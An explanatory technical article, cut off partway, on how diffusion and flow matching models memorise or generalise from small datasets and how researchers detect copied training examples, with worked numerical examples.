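# Memorisation and generalisation in generative models trained on small datasets: how each is measured and why they trade off

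## What do memorisation and generalisation mean for a generative model?

A generative model is a computer program that takes in a collection of examples, such as photographs or molecules, and produces new items of the same kind. The *true distribution* is every item the source of the examples could have produced, together with how likely each one is. For portraits, it covers every portrait someone might have taken, so nobody can write it down. The *training set* is the finite number of examples collected from it. Training turns those examples into a *learned distribution*, which is the probability the model assigns to each possible item. A *sample* is one item drawn from the learned distribution. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) write in *The Principles of Diffusion Models* that the aim is for the learned distribution to come close enough to the true one to stand in for it.

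A generative model must learn the true distribution from a finite set of training examples. *Memorisation* means producing copies or near-copies of those examples. *Generalisation* means producing samples that are both new and faithful to the true distribution. When the examples are few and the neural network is large, copying is a real possibility, and it is easy to miss because a copied photograph can look as good as the original.

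### A perfect fit in prediction and in generation

Most intuitions about overfitting come from supervised learning, where a model predicts a label for each input, such as the name of the object in a picture. Classical theory held that a model flexible enough to fit any training labels would predict badly on new data. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, after replacing its labels with random ones. The networks could fit these labels only by memorising them, and they still reached zero loss on the training set. Yet when the same networks are trained on the real labels, they have low error on both the training set and new photographs (*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, 2026), which researchers call benign overfitting.

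According to *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (2026), a generative model with zero training loss typically reproduces its training examples with only small perturbations. The detailed theory is complicated, but the basic reason is simple. Fitting a predictor exactly to its training labels fixes its output only at the training inputs, so it may still be right between them. A learned distribution has less freedom because its probabilities must total one. Concentrating probability on the training examples leaves less for everything else, and the model's samples come from where the probability is concentrated.

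Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues (2026) prove a strong version of this for diffusion models, a leading type of image generator, in *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models*. They show that overfitting and good generalisation cannot occur together unless the number of examples grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 numbers, so the exception is not much use in practice, at least if the dimension that matters is the number of raw pixel values.

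### Two training points and a bell curve on each

A kernel density estimate is about the simplest generative model there is, and it can both copy and generalise. The recipe is to place a Gaussian (a bell curve) of width $s$ on each training point and average the curves. With training points at 0 and 1, the learned density is

$$q_s(x)=\frac{1}{2s\sqrt{2\pi}}\left[e^{-x^2/(2s^2)}+e^{-(x-1)^2/(2s^2)}\right].$$

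To draw a sample, toss a coin to choose 0 or 1, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$. Suppose the same source also yielded a point at 0.4, which stayed out of the training set. Such a point is *held-out data*. The table gives the natural logarithm of the density at a training point and at the held-out point, for three widths. (A density, unlike a probability, can exceed one, so its logarithm can be positive.)

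| Width $s$ | Log-density at a training point | Log-density at 0.4 | Where the samples fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +1.38 | −30.6 | About 95% within 0.1 of a training point |
| 0.5 | −0.79 | −0.73 | About 98% between −1 and 2 |
| 5 | −2.54 | −2.53 | More than three quarters outside −1 to 2 |

With the narrow width, the estimate copies the training data, so its samples are 0 and 1 with a little noise, and it assigns almost no density to an ordinary new point. The middle width moves some density from the training points to the space between and around them, where 0.4 lies. At width 5, the estimate is one broad hump, and most samples land far from all the data.

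Training likelihood is no help in choosing between the three widths. Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, note that it goes to infinity as the width shrinks to zero, so maximising it selects a model that only copies the training data. They describe the classical remedy as finding a width with a small *generalisation gap*, the difference between log-likelihood on training data and on held-out data. In this example the gap is about 32 at the narrow width and close to zero at the other two. A small gap therefore rules out the copier but does not distinguish the good model from the blurred one. The held-out log-density itself does distinguish them, and it peaks at a width of about 0.49.

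One held-out point is weak evidence. If the source almost always produced values very close to 0 or 1, the model with the narrow width would be right and 0.4 would be a rare exception. Whether closeness to the training set amounts to copying depends on how close new data from the same source would be to that set.

The example also applies to diffusion models. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) explains that when these models are trained to convergence on a finite dataset, they learn the same kind of mixture, with a Gaussian on every training example. The noise level corresponds to the width.

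### Novelty and fidelity

Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, argue that people use "generalisation" for two properties, and that a model can have one without the other. *Novelty* is how much samples differ from the training examples. *Fidelity*, or sample quality, is how realistic the samples are and how well they match the true distribution. A model that outputs pure noise is perfectly novel but has no fidelity, and the estimate with width 5 is close to this case. The estimate with width 0.05 comes close to copying the training set, which would give high fidelity but no novelty.

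A copier has high fidelity only in a limited sense. Each copy is as realistic as a real example, and a large batch of copies resembles real data in its averages. But the true distribution also covers the regions between and beyond the training examples, where the copier puts almost no probability. Researchers who look at samples, singly or in aggregate, will tend to miss this defect. Likelihood on held-out data reveals it, as with the −30.6 above.

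### Copying, dropped modes and overtraining

People often lump other failures together with copying. Meehan and colleagues formally distinguish *data-copying* from *over-representation*. A model is data-copying if, in some region of the space, its samples are systematically closer to the training set than fresh draws from the true distribution are. More exactly, if we pick one generated sample and one fresh draw at random from that region, the generated sample is the farther of the two from its nearest training example less than half the time. A model over-represents a region if it puts much more probability there than the true distribution does. The reverse fault, leaving out a whole cluster of the data, is called *mode dropping*.

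Either fault can occur without the other. Suppose the true distribution has two equal clusters, and a model reproduces one perfectly but never generates samples from the other. It has dropped a mode and over-represented the remaining one without copying any training examples. A model that outputs random picks from its training set copies everything but represents each region in about the right proportion, so it will pass tests that check only the proportions.

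Copying also differs from *overtraining*, in which training runs too long and performance on held-out data falls behind performance on the training set. *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models* (van den Burg and Williams, 2021) treats overtraining as a global property of a model and memorisation as something that can be local. For example, if there were a third training point at 10, in a thinly populated stretch where true values run from 5 to 15, a model with width 0.5 would place nearly all its samples from that stretch within one unit of 10, even though it behaved normally between 0 and 1.

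They define memorisation differently from the definition above, as how much the log-probability of a training example falls when the example is left out of training. They measured it in variational autoencoders, models that compress each example to a short code and decode it again, trained on images of handwritten digits. At the lower of two learning rates, there was no gap between training and held-out loss, but one digit still had a log-probability of about −97 when it was in the training set, typical for its class, and about −178 when it was not. The model clearly depended on that single image. The score does not show whether the model would ever output a copy of it.

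Marion and Wu call memorisation and generalisation incompatible, while van den Burg and Williams hold that both can occur in one model. The conflict is only apparent, because Marion and Wu's claim concerns a model that has *fully* memorised its data. A model that has memorised only part of its data can copy in one region and generalise in another, which is probably the more useful way to think about models trained on small, uneven datasets.

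### How diffusion and flow matching models work

A *diffusion model* generates by removing noise step by step. Its core is the *denoiser*, a neural network that predicts the clean example from a noisy one at a given noise level. In the formulation of Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, training repeats a short loop:

1. Pick a training image at random, and pick a noise level $\sigma$.
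2. Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel.
3. Give the noisy image and $\sigma$ to the network, which outputs a guess at the clean image.
4. Adjust the network to shrink the squared difference between the guess and the original.

At very high noise the input carries almost no information, so the best guess approaches the average of the whole dataset (0.5 for the two training points above). At low noise the best guess is close to the input.

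The denoiser $D$ also gives the *score*, which is the gradient of the log-density of the noisy data. The score at a noisy image $x$ equals $(D(x;\sigma)-x)/\sigma^2$, so it points from $x$ towards the denoiser's guess, and the density at $x$ rises in that direction.

Sampling starts from an image of pure noise. Each step of the simplest sampler lowers the noise level by some fraction and moves the image that fraction of the way towards the denoiser's current guess. For instance, going from level 10 to level 8 moves the image a fifth of the way. The last step lowers the noise level to zero, so the image becomes the denoiser's guess. Karras and colleagues add a correction to each step and need 35 network evaluations to generate a CIFAR-10 image.

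*Flow matching* trains a velocity field that carries random noise to data along a continuous path. Lipman, Havasi and colleagues (2024), in *Flow Matching Guide and Code*, give the plainest version:

1. Draw a training example $x_1$, a noise vector $x_0$ and a time $t$ between 0 and 1.
2. Form the blend $x_t = t\,x_1 + (1-t)\,x_0$.
3. Train the network, given $x_t$ and $t$, to output the velocity $x_1 - x_0$, again under squared error.

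Sampling starts from fresh noise and follows the velocities from $t=0$ to $t=1$. *Image Generation Models* (2026) describes this using $N$ equal steps, each of which adds $1/N$ times the network's output to the current point.

Diffusion and flow models are closely related, so findings about copying in one are usually relevant to the other. Lai and colleagues identify a learned, time-dependent velocity field as the basis of both, and Marion and Wu use a flow formulation in the experiments they call "diffusion".

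Lipman and colleagues' demonstration code draws 256 new points from a synthetic two-dimensional shape in each of 10,000 training rounds, so training almost never repeats a point. With a small dataset, such as 500 brain scans, training has to keep reusing the same examples. The loss formula looks the same, but its exact minimum is now a model that outputs those 500 scans.

### Held-out loss, NLL and FID

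*Held-out loss* is the training loss computed on held-out examples without updating the network. We add noise to each example, let the network guess, and record the error. For a diffusion model, neither this loss nor the training loss can reach zero, because noise destroys information that no denoiser can restore. The term "zero training loss" is therefore imprecise here, and the relevant value is the lowest attainable loss.

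*Held-out likelihood* is the log-probability that a model gives to held-out data. Its negative, averaged over $N$ held-out examples, is the negative log-likelihood or *NLL*:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log q(x_i).$$

A lower held-out NLL is better, and the three kernel estimates have values of 30.6, 0.73 and 2.53. Minimising the expected NLL on data from the true distribution is the same as minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the learned one. That divergence becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to anything the true distribution can produce, which is why held-out NLL is so high for a model that copies its training data. Diffusion models usually provide only a bound on the likelihood or an approximation to it.

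Most image researchers judge samples by *FID*, the Fréchet Inception Distance, which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced. They pass generated and reference images through Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, and record its internal features. If the features have mean $m$ and covariance $C$ for the generated images, and $m_r$ and $C_r$ for the reference images, then

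$$\text{FID} = \|m-m_r\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(C + C_r - 2(C\,C_r)^{1/2}\right).$$

A lower FID is again better. FID uses only the means and covariances of image features in one chosen feature space, and *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) warns that the score depends strongly on preprocessing and on the number of images.

The same formula can be applied to the raw numbers of the kernel example, with the two training points as the reference set. The training points have mean 0.5 and variance 0.25, and the estimate with width $s$ has mean 0.5 and variance $0.25+s^2$. The distances for the three widths are about 0.000006, 0.04 and 20, so the narrowest estimate, which nearly copies the training points, scores by far the best. *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation* (2025) notes that real models can also drive a Fréchet distance to the training set to zero by reproducing the training data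 exactly.

### Why small datasets make this pressing

Models trained at large scale rarely copy their training data, according to Marion and Wu, mostly because they have so much of it that training usually stops long before copying would begin. Many scientific and medical datasets are too small to prevent copying in this way.

Hospitals would like to share synthetic scans instead of real ones, but this defeats the purpose if the synthetic scans are copies of real ones. Dar and colleagues examined this use in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data* (2024). According to *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026), they detected memorisation of about 37% of patient scans across models of CT, MRI and X-ray images, and warned that someone could trace a copy back to the patient.

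In chemistry, memorisation mainly makes a generator less useful, because proposing known materials discovers nothing new. In *All-atom Diffusion Transformers* (2025), models trained on 27,000 crystals produced a larger share of stable crystals as they grew from 32 million to 450 million parameters, but a smaller share that were stable, unique and novel. *GLASS* (2026) similarly reports that validity rises and novelty falls during the training of a flow model for metal-organic frameworks, which are porous crystals. The paper's novelty measure can count close variants of training structures as novel, so the true loss of novelty may be larger.

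Data can be even scarcer in single-cell biology. One dataset in *Flow Matching for Count Data* (2026) records the activity of 13,913 genes in 2,930 cells. Of these cells, 2,344 are available for training, so there are about six genes to model for every training cell.

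## Why would a perfectly trained diffusion or flow model only copy its training set?

For any finite training set, one denoiser, the *memorising optimum*, minimises the training loss exactly, and we can write it down without training a model. A sampler that uses this denoiser produces only training examples, so a real diffusion model can generate new samples only if its denoiser differs from the optimum.

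### The best denoiser for a finite training set

Karras and colleagues derive the optimum in a few lines. Take training examples $y_1,\dots,y_N$ and fix a noise level $\sigma$. Write $\phi_\sigma(x-y_i)$ for the Gaussian density of reaching the noisy image $x$ from example $y_i$. The average loss of a denoiser $D$ is then

$$L(D)=\int \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi_\sigma(x-y_i)\,\|D(x)-y_i\|^2\,dx .$$

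The same noisy image $x$ could have come from any of the examples, but the network sees only $x$ and must give a single answer. If the network is flexible enough, its answer at one $x$ does not constrain its answer at another, so we can minimise the expression inside the integral separately at every $x$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$D^*(x;\sigma)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,y_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\exp\left(-\|x-y_i\|^2/2\sigma^2\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\left(-\|x-y_j\|^2/2\sigma^2\right)} .$$

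So the best guess is a weighted average of the training examples. The weights are a *softmax* of the negative squared distances divided by $2\sigma^2$. The softmax exponentiates each value and divides it by the total, so the weights add to one. Each weight $w_i$ is also the probability that $x$ started out as $y_i$. The true distribution affects the formula only through the $N$ examples drawn from it.

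The noise level $\sigma$ controls how evenly the weights are spread. As $\sigma$ grows, the exponents approach zero, every weight approaches $1/N$, and the guess approaches the mean of the dataset. As $\sigma$ shrinks, small differences in distance produce large differences in weight, and the guess approaches the nearest training example.

At intermediate noise levels, the optimum can look as if it generalises. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, placed training points around a circle and plotted the optimum's predictions at three noise levels. At 28 the predictions gathered near the centre of the circle, at 2.8 they roughly traced its outline, and at 0.63 they sat on the training points. The intermediate stage does not prevent copying, because sampling continues to low noise.

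Labels make copying worse because, as Kaiser and Kollmann note, the optimum for a label-conditioned model averages only over the training examples with the requested label. If only one image has that label, the optimum returns that image at every noise level.

### One sampling path, from noise to a copy

Two training points, now at −1 and +1, are enough to show the whole process. The common factors in the two weights cancel and leave $e^{x/\sigma^2}$ for +1 and $e^{-x/\sigma^2}$ for −1, so

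$$D^*(x;\sigma)=\frac{e^{x/\sigma^2}-e^{-x/\sigma^2}}{e^{x/\sigma^2}+e^{-x/\sigma^2}}=\tanh\left(\frac{x}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

For a noisy value of $x=0.3$, the best guess of the clean value at $\sigma=2$ is about 0.07, close to the mean of the two training points. At $\sigma=0.5$ it is 0.83, and at $\sigma=0.2$ it is within a millionth of 1. A new sample could reasonably fall at 0.3, but at low noise the optimal model maps that value almost exactly to the training point +1.

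Now suppose sampling starts at noise level 4 with $x=2$, and each step except the last halves the noise level. Each of these steps moves $x$ halfway to the current guess, and the last step moves it all the way.

| Noise level | Position $x$ | Weight on +1 | Guess $D^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.00 | 56% | 0.12 |
| 2 | 1.06 | 63% | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 79% | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 99.3% | 0.99 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 100% | 1.00 |
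| 0 | 1.00 | | |

At first the path drifts towards the mean. Once the noise level is below 1, the weight on +1 dominates, and the path's endpoint matches that training point to ten decimal places. With very small steps instead, every path that starts above 0 ends at +1, and every path that starts below 0 ends at −1. A path that starts at exactly 0 would stay there, but Gaussian noise has zero probability of starting it there.

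### The same optimum in flow matching

Flow matching has the same problem. Bertrand, Gagneux and colleagues (2025), in *On the Closed-Form of Flow Matching*, write the velocity field that minimises its loss on $N$ examples as

$$u^*(x,t)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i\,\frac{y_i-x}{1-t},$$

where the weights $\lambda_i$ are the softmax of $-\|x-t\,y_i\|^2/2(1-t)^2$. Each term is the velocity that would carry $x$ in a straight line to $y_i$ in the time left. The weights are in fact the diffusion weights in other units: dividing $x$ by $t$ turns it into a training example with noise of level $(1-t)/t$. Halfway through the flow, for example, the noise level is 1.

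*Carré du champ flow matching* (Bamberger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes the distribution of the flow's points at time $t$ as a mixture of $N$ Gaussians centred on $t\,y_1,\dots,t\,y_N$, where $y_1,\dots,y_N$ are the training points. The width of each Gaussian shrinks steadily from 1 at $t=0$ to $\sigma_{\min}$, which the designer chooses, at $t=1$. The centres have then reached the training points, so the result is a kernel density estimate of width $\sigma_{\min}$. Most practitioners set $\sigma_{\min}$ to zero, in which case the flow produces only training examples, each with probability $1/N$.

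That result concerns the distribution as a whole. In *How Do Flow Matching Models Memorize and Generalize in Sample Data Subspaces?*, Gao and Li (2024) prove that the individual paths end at training points, apart from a finite set of exceptions such as the path above that starts at exactly 0.

### The moment a path commits to one example

In the two-point example, the path settles on one training point around noise level 1. With thousands of images, this happens at much higher noise because images have so many dimensions. Suppose two images differ by 0.2 in each of their 3,072 values, and we add noise of level 2 to one of them. A single value barely helps identify the original image, since it shifts the odds by a factor of only about 1.005. But these factors multiply across all 3,072 values, giving typical odds of nearly five million to one in favour of the right image.

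Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, work out when this commitment happens for a model that has learned the memorising optimum. They use methods from statistical physics, in the limit where both the dimension and the dataset are large. A sampling path starts out as little more than random noise. At the *speciation time* it commits to a broad class of images, such as pandas rather than seashores. Later, at the *collapse time*, it commits to one training example, and from then on it can only end in a copy. Gao and Li prove that paths in flow matching settle on clusters in the same order, from broad to fine. (With training points only at −1 and +1, the two moments coincide, because each class has one member. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) has a one-dimensional example with six training points in two clusters,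 where they separate.)

Biroli and colleagues explain the collapse time by comparing volumes. In high dimensions, adding noise to a training example moves it near the surface of a ball centred on that example, and the ball grows with the noise level. At high noise the $N$ balls overlap and cover the whole region where noisy versions of true images lie, so the optimum behaves as if it had been computed from the true distribution. As the noise decreases, the balls shrink and eventually separate. Collapse happens at the noise level where their total volume equals the volume of the region they would need to cover.

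For data in Gaussian clusters with standard deviation $s$ in each of $d$ dimensions, the volume of the noisy region grows as $(s^2+\sigma^2)^{d/2}$ and that of the balls as $N\sigma^d$. Setting these equal gives their formula, converted here from their time variable to a noise level:

$$\sigma_C=\frac{s}{\sqrt{N^{2/d}-1}} .$$

More data lowers $\sigma_C$, which delays collapse, but the exponent $2/d$ makes the effect small. With $d=3{,}072$, going from 1,000 examples to 50,000 lowers $\sigma_C$ only from about 15 times the spread of the data to about 12 times. Lowering it to a tenth of the spread would take roughly ten billion examples in 10 dimensions, $10^{100}$ in 100 dimensions and more than $10^{3{,}000}$ in 3,072. The required dataset size grows exponentially with the dimension, which agrees with what Farghly and colleagues proved by other means.

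These figures overstate the problem for photographs. Neighbouring pixels are correlated, so real images fill much less volume than the formula assumes, and collapse comes at a lower noise level, though still early. In *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026) calculated bounds for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, whose pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.5. With probability at least 0.95, the original image still has over 95% of the weight on average at noise levels up to 2.25. An image with that much noise looks mostly like static. They can guarantee that no single image dominates only from a noise level of about 22.5, so collapse happens somewhere between 2.25 and 22.5.

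Bertrand and colleagues measured the effect of dimension directly. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the optimal velocity starts pointing almost exactly at a single image before $t=0.2$, so it has effectively one target for more than four fifths of the flow. For the same number of points on a two-dimensional shape, this happens much later. When they varied the resolution of one set of photographs, the switch to a single target was sharper at higher resolutions.

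Biroli and colleagues also tested their prediction on trained networks. They paused the sampler partway, copied the unfinished image, and let the two copies continue with different random noise. If both ended on the same training image, the path had already committed to that image before the split. They also recorded the last time a path's nearest training image changed. On subsets of ImageNet (2,000 images) and LSUN (200 images), the two measurements agreed well with each other and with the predicted collapse time. The datasets had to be this small because with more images the networks could not represent the optimum at low noise. The experiment supports the theory for networks close to the memorising optimum, but it is not evidence that larger models collapse. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) finds the same stages and criteria in diffusion models for discrete data.

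### An accurate score can still give blurred copies

Several theorems guarantee that if the learned score is close to the true score on average, the samples follow a distribution close to the true one. Li, Chen and Li (2024), in *A Good Score Does not Lead to A Good Generative Model*, argue that this guarantee is weaker than it sounds and does not rule out copying, with the memorising optimum as their counterexample.

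The true score is an average over the true distribution, and the optimum replaces it with an average over $N$ examples. By the law of large numbers, the squared error shrinks like $1/N$, so with enough examples the optimum has an accurate score and the guarantee applies. But without early stopping, the optimum generates only the training set. Samplers usually stop at a small time $\delta$ because the score diverges as the noise approaches zero. Li and colleagues show that the output at that point is approximately the training set blurred by a Gaussian of width $\sqrt{1-e^{-2\delta}}$.

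In a two-dimensional Gaussian example with $\delta=0.01$, a blur of about 0.14, samples from the optimum bunch around the training points, whereas samples from the true score spread out like fresh data. On CIFAR-10, the optimum produces slightly blurred copies of training images.

Both halves are correct, but the conclusion needs a qualification. The guarantee is in *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. Landing within a certain distance of a training example is one such event, so if the error is small, the optimum's samples land near training examples hardly more often than fresh draws with the same slight noise would. By Meehan and colleagues' definition, that is not data-copying. The sampler still picks a training example and blurs it, but the examples are so dense that this makes little difference.

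No image dataset is nearly that dense. In the Gaussian case, Li and colleagues' theorem requires a number of examples that grows as $(1/2\delta)^{(d+4)/2}$. For $\delta=0.01$, this factor is 125,000 in two dimensions and about $10^{2{,}600}$ for a CIFAR-10 image. With realistic amounts of data, the optimum's score is accurate above the collapse noise level but badly wrong below it, so accuracy at high noise does not prevent copying.

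### Trained networks that do not copy

In practice, a well-trained diffusion model is useful, although the argument above predicts that it would only copy its training set. Gu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, trained the model of Karras and colleagues on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They counted a generated image as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. By this measure, every image from the memorising optimum would be a copy. They found no copies among 10,000 images from the trained network, at any stage of their standard training run.

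The theory does describe networks trained on very little data. When Bertrand and colleagues trained a network of 34 million parameters on 10 images, its velocities closely matched the optimal ones, and the match got worse as they added images. Dodson and colleagues found that 92.2% of samples were copies when the training set had 1,000 images, and that none were copies when it had 50,000.

So a network produces new images only if it does not reach the minimum of its training loss. That alone does not explain why the images are convincing, since most errors in a denoiser would produce noise or blur instead of a realistic new photograph.

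## Can distances to the nearest training example reveal copying?

The simplest way to check a sample for copying is to find the nearest training example and look at them side by side. To count copies among thousands of samples, researchers need a rule for how close is too close. Some tests compare the distance to the nearest training example with the sample's distances to other training examples, and others use held-out data for the comparison.

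### The nearest-neighbour ratio

A single distance cut-off for all images works badly for detecting copies. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini et al., 2023) generated about a million images from 16 diffusion models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, and searched the training data for near matches. Distance was the root-mean-square difference between pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a strict cut-off of 0.05, nearly all the matches were plain blue skies or green landscapes, which resemble each other. One new image of a sky was 0.06 from its nearest training image, while a real copy was 0.07 from its original. Distances to the other training images distinguished the two, because the sky was about as close to many of them and the copy was more than 0.2 from almost all of them.

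The *nearest-neighbour ratio* makes this comparison with just one other image. If $y_{(1)}$ and $y_{(2)}$ are the nearest and second-nearest training examples to a sample $x$, the ratio is

$$r(x)=\frac{\|x-y_{(1)}\|}{\|x-y_{(2)}\|}.$$

*Diffusion Probabilistic Models Generalize When They Fail to Memorize* (Yoon, Choi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the threshold of 1/3. Gu and colleagues, who used it for their CIFAR-10 counts, describe it as an empirical choice that agrees well with what people see as copying. The *memorised fraction* is the share of samples whose ratio is below the threshold.

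The rule is still in use. Sterling, Bugallo and Tirer (2026), in *Reducing Diffusion Model Memorization with Higher Order Langevin Dynamics*, apply it to models trained on small sets of faces and CIFAR-10 images. Other researchers choose different thresholds: *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) requires only that the nearest image be 1.5 times closer than the second, and *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics* (2026) also tries 1/6 and 1/12. The choice can change the verdict on a sample:

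| Two smallest distances | Ratio | Threshold 2/3 | Threshold 1/3 | Threshold 1/6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 9 | 0.22 | copy | copy | new |
| 5 and 9 | 0.56 | copy | new | new |
| 2 and 2.1 | 0.95 | new | new | new |

Memorised fractions from papers with different thresholds are therefore not comparable. Trends within one paper are more reliable, and those in *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics* held at both stricter thresholds. The threshold also matters less when few samples fall near it. In *Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models for Tabular Data* (2024), for example, the ratios for models trained with the paper's method of reducing copying cluster near 0 and 1.

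A new sample's ratio can also fall below 1/3 by chance. Suppose the training examples around the sample are spread evenly in $d$ dimensions, and the second-nearest is at distance $R$. The nearest is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius $R$ around the sample, and a ball of radius $R/3$ fills $3^{-d}$ of that volume. So the chance of a false alarm is 1/3 in one dimension, 1/9 in two, and 1/59,049 in ten. A ratio below 1/3 is therefore strong evidence of copying for photographs but weak evidence for a table with two or three columns, where researchers should first check how often held-out examples fall below the threshold.

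### What the ratio misses

The last row of the table shows the case where the training set contains the same photograph twice. A generated copy is then close to both versions, so the ratio is near 1 even if every other training image is far away. This is a serious flaw because models are most likely to copy duplicated images. Nasr and colleagues put the difference in likelihood at orders of magnitude, and CIFAR-10 contains many duplicates.

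Their own *calibrated distance* is more robust. It divides the distance to the nearest training image by half the average distance to the 50 nearest. Suppose a copy is 2 from the original, 2.1 from a duplicate, and 9 from each of the next 48 images. The average is 8.7, so the calibrated distance is 0.46. For an image of blue sky whose 50 nearest training images are all about equally far away, it is about 2. One duplicate hardly changes an average over 50 images, although 50 duplicates would hide the copy again.

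With this measure, Nasr and colleagues found copies of 1,280 different training images, or about 2.5% of CIFAR-10. They counted each image only once, so at least one sample in about 820 was a copy. At that rate, a batch of 10,000 samples would contain about 12 copies, and a batch of 1,024, the number Sterling and colleagues use for each measurement, about one. If no copies are found among $n$ samples, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence, which is 0.3% for 1,024 samples.

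Gu and colleagues found no copies among 10,000 images from a model trained on all of CIFAR-10. The small number of samples cannot explain this, because finding none would be very unlikely if the true rate were one in 820. Their training set was twice as large, which should reduce copying, but their test could not detect copies of duplicated images. Their result is good evidence that copying was rare, but probably not that it was absent.

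*Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models via Basin Geometry* (2026) points out that the memorised fraction also does not measure how many training examples a model reproduces. If 900 of 1,000 samples are copies, the fraction is 90% whether they reproduce one training image or 900 different ones. Reproducing 900 is much worse for patient privacy. Dar and colleagues reported a figure of about 37% of patient scans, but this is a share of the training data, so it is not comparable with a memorised fraction.

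### Comparing images by their features

Pixel distances can be large even between images that look the same. Shifting an image of alternating black and white columns, each one pixel wide, sideways by one pixel changes every pixel from black to white or back, so the distance is 1, the largest possible. Saving an image as a medium-quality JPEG moves it by only about 0.02. Real photographs are smoother than stripes, so a small shift changes them less, but the problem still arises in practice. Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, trains on random square crops of its images, and Nasr and colleagues note that a proper check therefore has to try every alignment of a sample with the full photograph. Many smaller models also train on flipped or cropped images. Gu and colleagues avoided doing so because it makes what counts as a copy ambiguous.

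Researchers can instead pass both images through a trained network and compare the features it computes. Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, tested ten such networks on ten datasets, five of which they made by planting part of one image in another. SSCD, a network trained to give an image and heavily altered versions of it similar features, did best on these planted copies. In one of the five datasets, a diffusion model had painted new surroundings around a small patch of the original. SSCD scored 96 out of 100 at retrieving the source, while CLIP, a popular network that matches images with text, scored 9. But the best network depends on the kind of similarity a researcher wants to detect. On photographs of Paris landmarks, where the task is to find other pictures of the same building, SSCD scored 46 and the best network 72.

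Comparing whole images can miss a collage, such as a generated image with a car from one training photograph and a tree from another. The image can't be close to both photographs if they have nothing in common, because two images close to a third must be fairly close to each other. Somepalli and colleagues address this by splitting the features into chunks, comparing corresponding chunks, and keeping only the best match. Using this and other methods, they found full copies from models trained on 300 and 3,000 celebrity faces. For a model trained on 30,000, the closest matches were very similar faces but not the same pictures.

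Comparing features still requires choosing a threshold. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) used SSCD on images generated from real users' prompts, and about 1.2% scored above 0.5, which the paper treats as a possible duplicate. Some of these were false alarms caused by simple textures, as with the blue skies, and the search probably missed other copies, so the true rate could be lower or higher. *Memorization to Generalization* (2025) switched from pixel distance to LPIPS, a distance between network features, because a pixel threshold was hard to set for handwritten digits and clothing. The researchers chose the LPIPS threshold by trying 15 values on models trained with three dataset sizes, having already classed those models as memorising, generalising or in between. That is reasonable calibration, but the threshold is therefore not independent evidence for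 the classification.

Features are not always better than pixels, either. On CIFAR-10, Nasr and colleagues also tried CLIP features and a perceptual measure, and neither reliably found copies. In *SolidMark*, Kriplani, Pham and colleagues (2025) conclude more generally that existing measures have dataset-dependent biases, and that it is difficult to use them to establish whether a model has memorised a particular image.

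### Finding copies by repeated sampling

For very large models, comparing every sample with every training image takes too much computation. Two runs from different random noise should produce different pictures, so Nasr and colleagues first looked for near-identical samples from Stable Diffusion. They generated 500 images from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated training images. If at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, they predicted that the model had memorised an image, and only then compared the result with the training data.

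Plain grey backgrounds again caused false matches, so the researchers cut each image into 16 tiles and used the largest distance between corresponding tiles. They extracted 94 images that were within 0.15 of a training image, and found 13 more near-copies outside this cut-off by inspecting the top 1,000 candidates by eye. From Imagen, a larger Google model, they extracted 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated training images.

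So even models trained on very large datasets can copy, but these rates are a poor guide to how often they copy in ordinary use, because the search concentrated on the images most likely to be copied. The method also finds only copies that a model generates repeatedly from the same caption. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) describes another kind of copy that is easy to miss, in which a model reproduces a training image largely intact. To label such a copy correctly, a researcher has to retrieve the original and mask out the parts that vary.

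### Adding held-out data

Held-out data shows how close a new example would normally be to the training set. One test compares each generated sample's distance to the nearest training example with its distance to the nearest held-out example. If the two sets come from the same source and are the same size, about half of the samples from a model that does not copy should be closer to the training set than to the held-out set.

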